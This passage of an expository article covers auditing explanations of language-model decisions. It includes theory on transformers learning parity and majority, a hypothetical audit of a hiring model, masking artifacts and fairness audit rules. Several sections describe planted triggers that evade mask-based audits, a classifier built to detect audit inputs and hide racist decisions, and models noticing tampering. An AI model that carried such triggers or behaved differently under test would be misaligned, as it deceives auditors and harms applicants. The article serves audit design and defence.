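The trigger is nearly constant under uniform masks, so every uniform measurement makes it look like a constant. The masks that expose the trigger make majority look constant instead. When about 96 of the 101 parts are visible, majority always answers "yes", and an auditor who used only these masks would conclude that the model ignores its input. So it makes sense to test a surrogate at several keep probabilities and report each error separately, because an average could hide a failure at one of them.

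### What transformers learn

These examples matter more if trained networks compute similar functions. In 2024 the main evidence was that training favours functions with low average sensitivity, or total influence. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) showed that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum of the training loss, where small changes to the parameters ruin its accuracy. As inputs got longer, the minimum became steeper for parity but hardly changed for majority. This explained why training rarely finds parity even though some parameter settings compute it.

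Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. The output of an attention head in such a model is a ratio of sums that are linear in the input bits, so the model's average sensitivity is at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, whereas parity on n bits has average sensitivity n. Majority has average sensitivity of only about √n, and a single attention head can compute it by averaging the bits and comparing the result with one half. Two layers are enough to compute parity, so in deeper models the obstacle has to be training.

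Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how much of a transformer's parameter space computes a given function. They proved that for almost every parameter setting, once inputs are long enough, there are many strings on which no single bit flip changes the transformer's answer. Flipping any bit changes parity, so a transformer with random parameters fails to compute it with probability 1. They conclude that parity is provably unlearnable at such lengths.

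The proof applies to random parameters, and its extension to trained ones rests on an analogy with Bayesian inference and on experiments. The theorem also applies only to long enough inputs. It guarantees at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) insensitive strings of N bits, where D is the size of the model's internal vectors and L is the number of layers. For D = 768 and L = 12, this exceeds the total number of strings until N is over 200, so the guarantee can't hold for shorter inputs.

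The same theorem rules out copying the first bit of the input, yet every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained to do this on 100-bit strings learned it perfectly. All their models trained on majority also succeeded, while those trained on parity failed. The theorem assumes that layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the model, has no stabilising constant. Kövér and colleagues also prove that, with the positive constant used in practical models, no transformer can compute any non-constant decision with a fixed margin on arbitrarily long inputs. This limit excludes both majority and parity, so it can't explain why majority is easier to learn than parity.

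For realistic lengths, the training experiments are better evidence. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on inputs of 8 to 256 bits, with up to 65,536 examples and five runs per setting. The models learned majority at every length. In a separate test, some models trained on inputs of at most 32 bits computed majority correctly on 256-bit inputs. The models failed to learn parity even at eight bits, where only 256 inputs exist. With the largest training set, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%.

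The transformers did learn parities of two or three bits at fixed positions, but on inputs of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. A parity of three words needs only eight AND terms, so parities this small still fit in a short list.

### Simpler than the target, but not necessarily simple

Transformers can also learn a simpler function than the one that produced their training labels. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to seven of ten bits, to label clean bit strings, then flipped some of the input bits before training. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, but often got clean inputs wrong. They did worst when the best rule for noisy data was much less sensitive than the true function.

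That could have happened because the true function predicted the noisy data badly, so Peters and colleagues designed a test in which it predicts almost as well as the best rule for that data. The true function is "yes" when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.2. By their formula, the best rule for the noisy data is also "yes" when two bits are 1. This rule is right only 0.4 percentage points more often than the true function, but its average sensitivity is 2.6 instead of 3.5. The transformers moved towards this simpler rule. With an added training reward for sensitivity, some learned the true function, but only for a narrow range of reward strengths.

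The effect needs a lot of noise. Below a flip rate of about 10%, the true function was usually also the best rule for the noisy data. Even with more noise, the best rule may be only somewhat simpler than the true function. A random function of n bits has an average sensitivity of n/2, and the paper's formula for large n implies that at a flip rate of 0.2, the best rule for noisy data still has an average sensitivity of about 0.34n. A model that settled on this rule would be far too complicated for a short list.

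### From a learning bias to a short list

For parity, there is good evidence that training favours insensitive functions. An auditor can reasonably treat a long parity as improbable in a transformer that answers in a single pass, and can check for one with a few toggles. This evidence does not establish that training favours insensitive functions in general, or that such functions have short lists.

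The second half fails for majority. A majority vote over 1,000 sentences has a total influence of only about 25, and small transformers learn such functions easily. Many automated decisions are also supposed to pool evidence, as when a lender adds up the evidence in an application. An auditor of these models would do better to ask for a table of weights and a cut-off than for a list of patterns.

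The bias toward insensitive functions doesn't protect against triggers either, because a 20-word trigger has an average sensitivity of only 0.00004. Someone who plants a trigger would also choose training examples that contain it. Altabaa and colleagues chose examples in a similar way to teach transformers the AND of n bits. They set each bit to 1 with probability 2^(−1/n), which is 0.997 for 256 bits, so that half of the examples were positive. The transformers learned the task at every length up to 256. An AND of 256 bits is positive on about one in 10^77 uniform inputs, so an audit with uniform masks would in practice never find a positive input.

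Models that write out their reasoning may escape the bias altogether. Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that written steps greatly reduce the steepness that makes parity hard to learn, since the model can update a running answer one bit at a time. Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). None could reliably compute parity or majority on 128 bits with reasoning switched off. GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length once reasoning was switched on, and Altabaa and colleagues do not list parity among the exceptions.

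A reasoning model could therefore realistically compute a long parity when the answer depends on one. Suppose an account history has 40 entries, each of which toggles a fraud alert. A model that works through the visible entries in order will report the final state correctly, so its answer under masking is a parity of 40 parts, with about a trillion AND terms. Hiding the entries one at a time would reveal this in 41 model calls, because hiding any one of them would change the answer.

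## A worked audit: does a short list explain one automated decision?

This audit is hypothetical, but an auditor with permission to run the model could carry it out. A company uses a language model to screen job applications and instructs it to invite every applicant to an interview unless the application gives grounds for rejection. The model rejects a 40-sentence application, and the applicant complains. The model's developer then claims that ten conjunctions are the complete basis of the decision.

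Each conjunction names three sentences. The list predicts a rejection if all three sentences of at least one conjunction are visible, and an invitation otherwise. Only five sentences appear in it:

- sentence 7, a two-year gap in employment
- sentence 12, no experience with the company's software
- sentence 19, three jobs that each lasted under a year
- sentence 26, a salary request above the advertised range
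- sentence 33, a start date six months away

The list contains all ten possible groups of three from the five sentences, so it amounts to the single rule "reject if at least three of the five drawbacks are visible."

### Terms of the test

Before calling the model, the auditor fixes its version, instructions and random seed, so that the same text always gets the same answer. The developer can't change the list after this point. The auditor hides a sentence by deleting it.

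The auditor chooses two mask distributions. Uniform masks keep each sentence with probability 1/2. "Near" masks keep each of the five named sentences with probability 1/2 and every other sentence with probability 0.9, so they hide six of the 40 sentences on average.

Near masks treat the named sentences differently because, if the auditor kept every sentence with probability 0.9, at least three drawbacks would be visible on 99.1% of masks. A list that always predicted rejection would then look almost as good as the developer's. Under both of the chosen distributions, the developer's list predicts rejection on exactly half of the masks.

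The tolerance is 5% disagreement, and each test of the list uses 4,000 fresh masks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the auditor can be 99% confident for each test that the true disagreement rate is at most 2.4 percentage points above the observed one. With four tests, the auditor can be at least 96% confident that all four limits hold.

### Results

The list and the model disagree on 88 of 4,000 uniform masks, or 2.2%. The true rate is therefore at most 4.6%, which is within the tolerance.

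Next, the auditor checks the five named sentences using pairs of uniform random masks. The two masks in each pair agree on those five sentences and are independent on the rest. The model's answers differ in 112 of the 4,000 pairs (2.8%), which suggests that at least one other sentence affects them. Even the best rule based only on the five sentences therefore probably has an error of at least 1.4%.

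On near masks, the list does slightly worse, with 136 disagreements (3.4%) and an upper limit of 5.8%, just above the 5% tolerance. The auditor should therefore report at least 94% agreement instead of 95%. They shouldn't keep drawing masks until the limit falls below 5%, because stopping at a favourable moment would invalidate the stated confidence.

In the paired test on near masks, only 72 pairs (1.8%) differ. Some rule based on the five sentences is therefore wrong on about 1.8% of near masks, roughly half the error rate of the developer's list, so the list probably mishandles some combination of the five.

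Of the 136 disagreements on near masks, 112 occur when sentences 12 and 19 are the only visible drawbacks. With this combination, the list predicts an invitation, but the model usually rejects.

The auditor can check the masks closest to the real application without sampling, since only 821 masks hide at most two sentences, including the one that hides nothing. All of them leave at least three drawbacks visible, so the list predicts rejection, and the model rejects every time. The auditor then leaves the other 35 sentences visible and tries all 32 combinations of the five drawbacks, which takes 16 more calls. The list is right on 31 of the 32 combinations, and the exception is again the combination of 12 and 19.

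Starting from that exception, the auditor hides each of the other 35 sentences in turn. Only hiding sentence 31, "I captain my university's women's cricket team," changes the rejection to an invitation. The model therefore responds to an eleventh conjunction, of sentences 12, 19 and 31, and a single model call is enough to refute the developer's claim that the list is complete.

Finally, the auditor repeats both tests of the list but hides sentences differently, replacing each one with a sentence from someone else's application that was picked before the test.

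| Hidden sentences | Masks | Disagreements in 4,000 | List is right on at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| deleted | uniform | 88 | 95.4% |
| deleted | near | 136 | 94.2% |
| replaced | uniform | 172 | 93.3% |
| replaced | near | 148 | 93.9% |

The certificate could read:

For this application, model version and set of instructions, the ten conjunctions match the model's decision on at least 95% of uniform masks and at least 94% of near masks when masking deletes sentences, and on at least 93% of each when masking replaces them. These four bounds hold together with 96% confidence. The list and the model both reject on all 821 masks that delete at most two sentences. The list is incomplete, because it predicts an invitation when only sentences 7, 26 and 33 are deleted, but the model rejects. The audit took 24,872 model calls.

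### What the auditor may conclude

The auditor can tell the applicant that the list is a good guide to how the model responds when sentences are missing. They can also say that deleting any one or two sentences would not have led to an invitation. This includes sentence 31, so the mention of the cricket team did not decide this case.

The auditor can't say that the eleventh conjunction is the last one. It accounts for most of the disagreements, but 24 disagreements on near masks remain unexplained, and a pattern that needs many sentences at once would almost never show up on uniform masks. Adding the eleventh conjunction to the list would probably improve the fit, but the new list would have to be tested on new masks.

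The certificate also doesn't rule out the use of a protected attribute such as gender. The developer's list mentions no such attribute, and it passed the test on uniform masks even though the model responds to a sentence that reveals the applicant's gender. Hiding that sentence removes both "women's" and "cricket", so it can't show which word the model reacts to. To find out, the auditor would have to rewrite the sentence, for example by changing "women's" to "men's". If the applicant's name is at the top of the form, outside the 40 sentences, the masks never hide it.

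Indirect clues can matter in practice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black or a predominantly white college. That line alone biased the language models they tested, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of it. The bias shrank when they neutralised directions associated with race inside the models, which suggests that the models had inferred race, although a college can also signal prestige or region.

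Karvonen and Marks also found that models with little bias in simple tests became biased when the instructions included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An auditor should therefore test the model with the exact instructions the company uses, because a certificate for a simplified prompt may not apply to them.

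The certificate also gives no evidence about how the model works internally. The model might check ten conjunctions, or it might count drawbacks and compare the total with three. Both procedures give the same answer on every mask, so no masking test can distinguish them.

### Are masked applications too unnatural?

The main objection to this audit is that real applications don't arrive with half their sentences missing, so the model may be responding to the damage rather than to the absence of the information. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes this argument and recommends replacements that resemble the model's normal inputs.

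There is good evidence that such damage occurs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They found that how severe this bias is depends strongly on how much of the input is hidden.

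The choice of replacement can matter even more than the amount replaced. *OmniTrace* (2026) reports a test that hid a passage of text from a model that handles text, images and sound. Overwriting every token in the passage with the same average vector lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage was hidden, compared with 0.03 for blank tokens. The average vector thus made each token of the answer about 5.5 times less likely, while blank tokens made it only about 3% less likely.

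An explanation can also pass a test with one method of removing words and fail with another. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of words that an explanation method ranked highest and measured how much of the model's prediction survived without the rest. They then counted how often these words preserved more of the prediction than a random selection of the same size. They tested seven language models on four tasks, once deleting the other words and once replacing them with words from other texts. For explanations based on attention, the choice between deletion and replacement changed the verdict in 5 of the 28 cases. In the most extreme case, the explanation beat 86.4% of random selections with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement.

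One of several proposed remedies is to replace a word with a special mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* states that this avoids unnatural inputs, which is plausible for a model trained to fill in masked text. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that autoregressive models, which write one token after another and include most of today's chatbots, never learn to read any token as "no information here". Basu and Chakraborty avoid mask tokens in such models because these tokens lead to degenerate outputs.

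Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the model's outputs with a simple linear formula, which reduced the bias in tests on images, medical questions and tables. However, an auditor who applied the correction would be certifying a modified model. The correction's target is also questionable for an audit, because the formula is fitted to give masked inputs the same class as the complete input, even when the mask hides the evidence for that class.

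Basu and Chakraborty advise leaving the model as it is and reporting results for more than one replacement. Agreement between the results strengthens the evidence, and any gap indicates how uncertain the result is. In the worked audit, the error on uniform masks rises from 2.2% to 4.3% when the auditor replaces sentences instead of deleting them, perhaps because some of the new sentences contain drawbacks of their own. The gap is small enough that the list remains useful under both methods. Deleting whole sentences also leaves readable text, so doing this is probably less disruptive than blanking out individual words.

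The objection limits how far we can generalise from masked applications to applications people actually write. It doesn't make the certificate false, because the certificate is explicitly about masked applications.

### Models that recognise a test

Unnatural inputs create another problem, because a dishonest developer can detect them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that used only race to decide whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. They then trained a second model to distinguish real records from the altered ones that explanation methods create, and used it to send the altered records to a harmless classifier that relied on an irrelevant feature. The race-based classifier still handled the real records.

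The trick worked on LIME, which ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, even though the combined system still made the racist decision on every real record. It worked less well on SHAP, which ranked the irrelevant feature first for 84% of defendants.

A developer could cheat in this audit in the same way, by following the ten conjunctions when an application looks masked and using a different rule otherwise. Uniform masks would be easy to recognise because they delete about 20 sentences. Near masks offer better protection because an application that lacks six sentences may look genuine. The 821 masks closest to the real application offer little protection, because a dishonest system could reject all of them under either rule.

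Recent proposals make some kinds of cheating harder. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the provider labels a large set of inputs, and the auditor reads a random sample of the answers without revealing which ones, so the provider can't tailor its answers to the sample. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer cryptographically commits to a model before the auditor draws any test inputs, so the developer can't swap in a better-behaved model later.

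Neither safeguard would stop the trick that Slack and colleagues used if the auditor's inputs were all visibly masked. The developer could commit to a model that already contains the detector and treats every masked input in the large set alike. The auditor would need test inputs that the detector can't distinguish from real applications, or access to the system's code and parameters.

A language model might also notice masking even if nobody intended it to. The closest evidence concerns changes to text that the model wrote. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) summarises studies in which models detected tampering with their reasoning at modest rates, and warns that models tend to answer "yes" when asked directly whether tampering occurred. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also measures whether a model's continuation returns to its usual behaviour after someone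 has altered its earlier text. We can't infer from these results how often a model would notice missing sentences in a job application, or whether noticing would change its decision.

### From one applicant to all applicants

The certificate covers only one application. Sentence 12 in another letter may be about a hobby, so the list is meaningless there. To make a claim about applicants in general, the auditor has to sample applications as well as masks, and the developer has to supply a separate list for each application.

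The auditor could do this in two ways, which support different claims. The first is to draw 4,000 random applications and test one random mask on each. This takes only 4,000 calls, but it measures an average over all applicants, which could hide a group for whom the lists are usually wrong. The second is to run the full test, with 4,000 uniform masks, on each of 59 random applications. This takes 236,000 calls, and if all 59 pass, the auditor has 95% confidence that at least 95% of applications would pass.

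Averages are especially risky for claims about fairness. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) proves that a surrogate can misstate the difference in acceptance rates between two groups by at most its error rate divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If a surrogate is right for 95% of applicants and the smaller group makes up 10% of them, the limit is 0.05/0.10, or 50 percentage points. The misstatement could be that large if all the errors fell on the smaller group, because they would then affect half of its members.

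Ajarra and colleagues therefore skip the surrogate and estimate fairness and robustness from the model's large Fourier coefficients. Here the switches are features of a person, such as whether they are over 40, rather than visible or hidden sentences. The method starts with all the coefficients in one bucket, repeatedly splits buckets by whether a coefficient's set of features includes a particular one, and discards buckets with little weight. On criminal-justice records with a simple logistic regression model, its average error in estimating the difference between groups was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for random sampling.

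They prove that the number of samples needed to estimate that difference to within ε grows as 1/ε², and their lower bound matches this rate apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on confidence. For robustness and individual fairness, they give a rate of about 1/ε. Their formula for robustness mistakenly equates the probability that noise changes a decision with the noise stability, which falls as that probability rises. The experiments used small models on tables of data, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for a language model that reads free text.

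The task is much harder for people who can't choose the model's inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, imagine a group of job applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they received. Each explanation is a simple rule and a region of similar cases where the rule is supposed to hold. To check a rule, the group needs other applicants who fall in its region.

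Let λ be the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of applicants needed to estimate how often the explanations are inaccurate grows roughly as 1/λ. They also give a method that achieves this rate. If the smallest region covers one applicant in a million, the estimate may require millions of applicants. Finding one other person in the region isn't enough, because even a few cases there can give no information about whether the rule is usually right.

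Regions can be far smaller than that. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier distinguishes the middle sphere from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a straight boundary within a ball around the point either is wrong on at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data. In 40 dimensions, that fraction is about one case in 4 × 10^18.

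The auditor in the worked example avoids this problem because they can create as many masked versions of the application as they like. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditors need more access to the model. They add that even accurate explanations can mislead in other ways, so passing such an audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

Two papers from 2026 refine these limits. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* proves that the number of queries auditors need must grow with the complexity of the class of models they are trying to distinguish, even when they can choose their queries. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* reduces the auditor's share of the work. To verify a claim about an average to within g, the model's owner makes on the order of 1/g² evaluations, but the auditor makes only on the order of 1/g. For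 g = 1%, that is 10,000 against 100, ignoring constant factors. The share of masks on which a list agrees with a model is such an average, so this approach could suit our audit.

For hiring, comparing applicants directly is often more useful than a list of patterns. *PopResume* (2026) uses résumés that match US population statistics to separate differences due to job-relevant qualifications from those due to stand-ins for race or gender. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) constructs pairs of résumés for which the correct decision is known. Such tests also need control edits, because *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that rank applicants can react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to demographic ones. If changing "women's" to "men's" reverses a decision, the auditor should check whether changing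 "cricket" to "tennis" does too.

### What current audit rules ask for

Illinois enacted SB 315, a law on large AI developers, in July 2026. It requires annual independent audits of the safety practices for frontier models, the most advanced AI models (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). It also creates new duties to report risks from these models (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

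At the federal level, six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The accord containing these commitments is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

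As reported, both sets of audits concern how companies manage risk, and neither requires evidence that an explanation of an individual decision is accurate. A developer could meet these requirements without testing a list like the one in the worked audit. A company that uses someone else's model to reject applicants may not be covered at all, since the rules and commitments are aimed at model developers.
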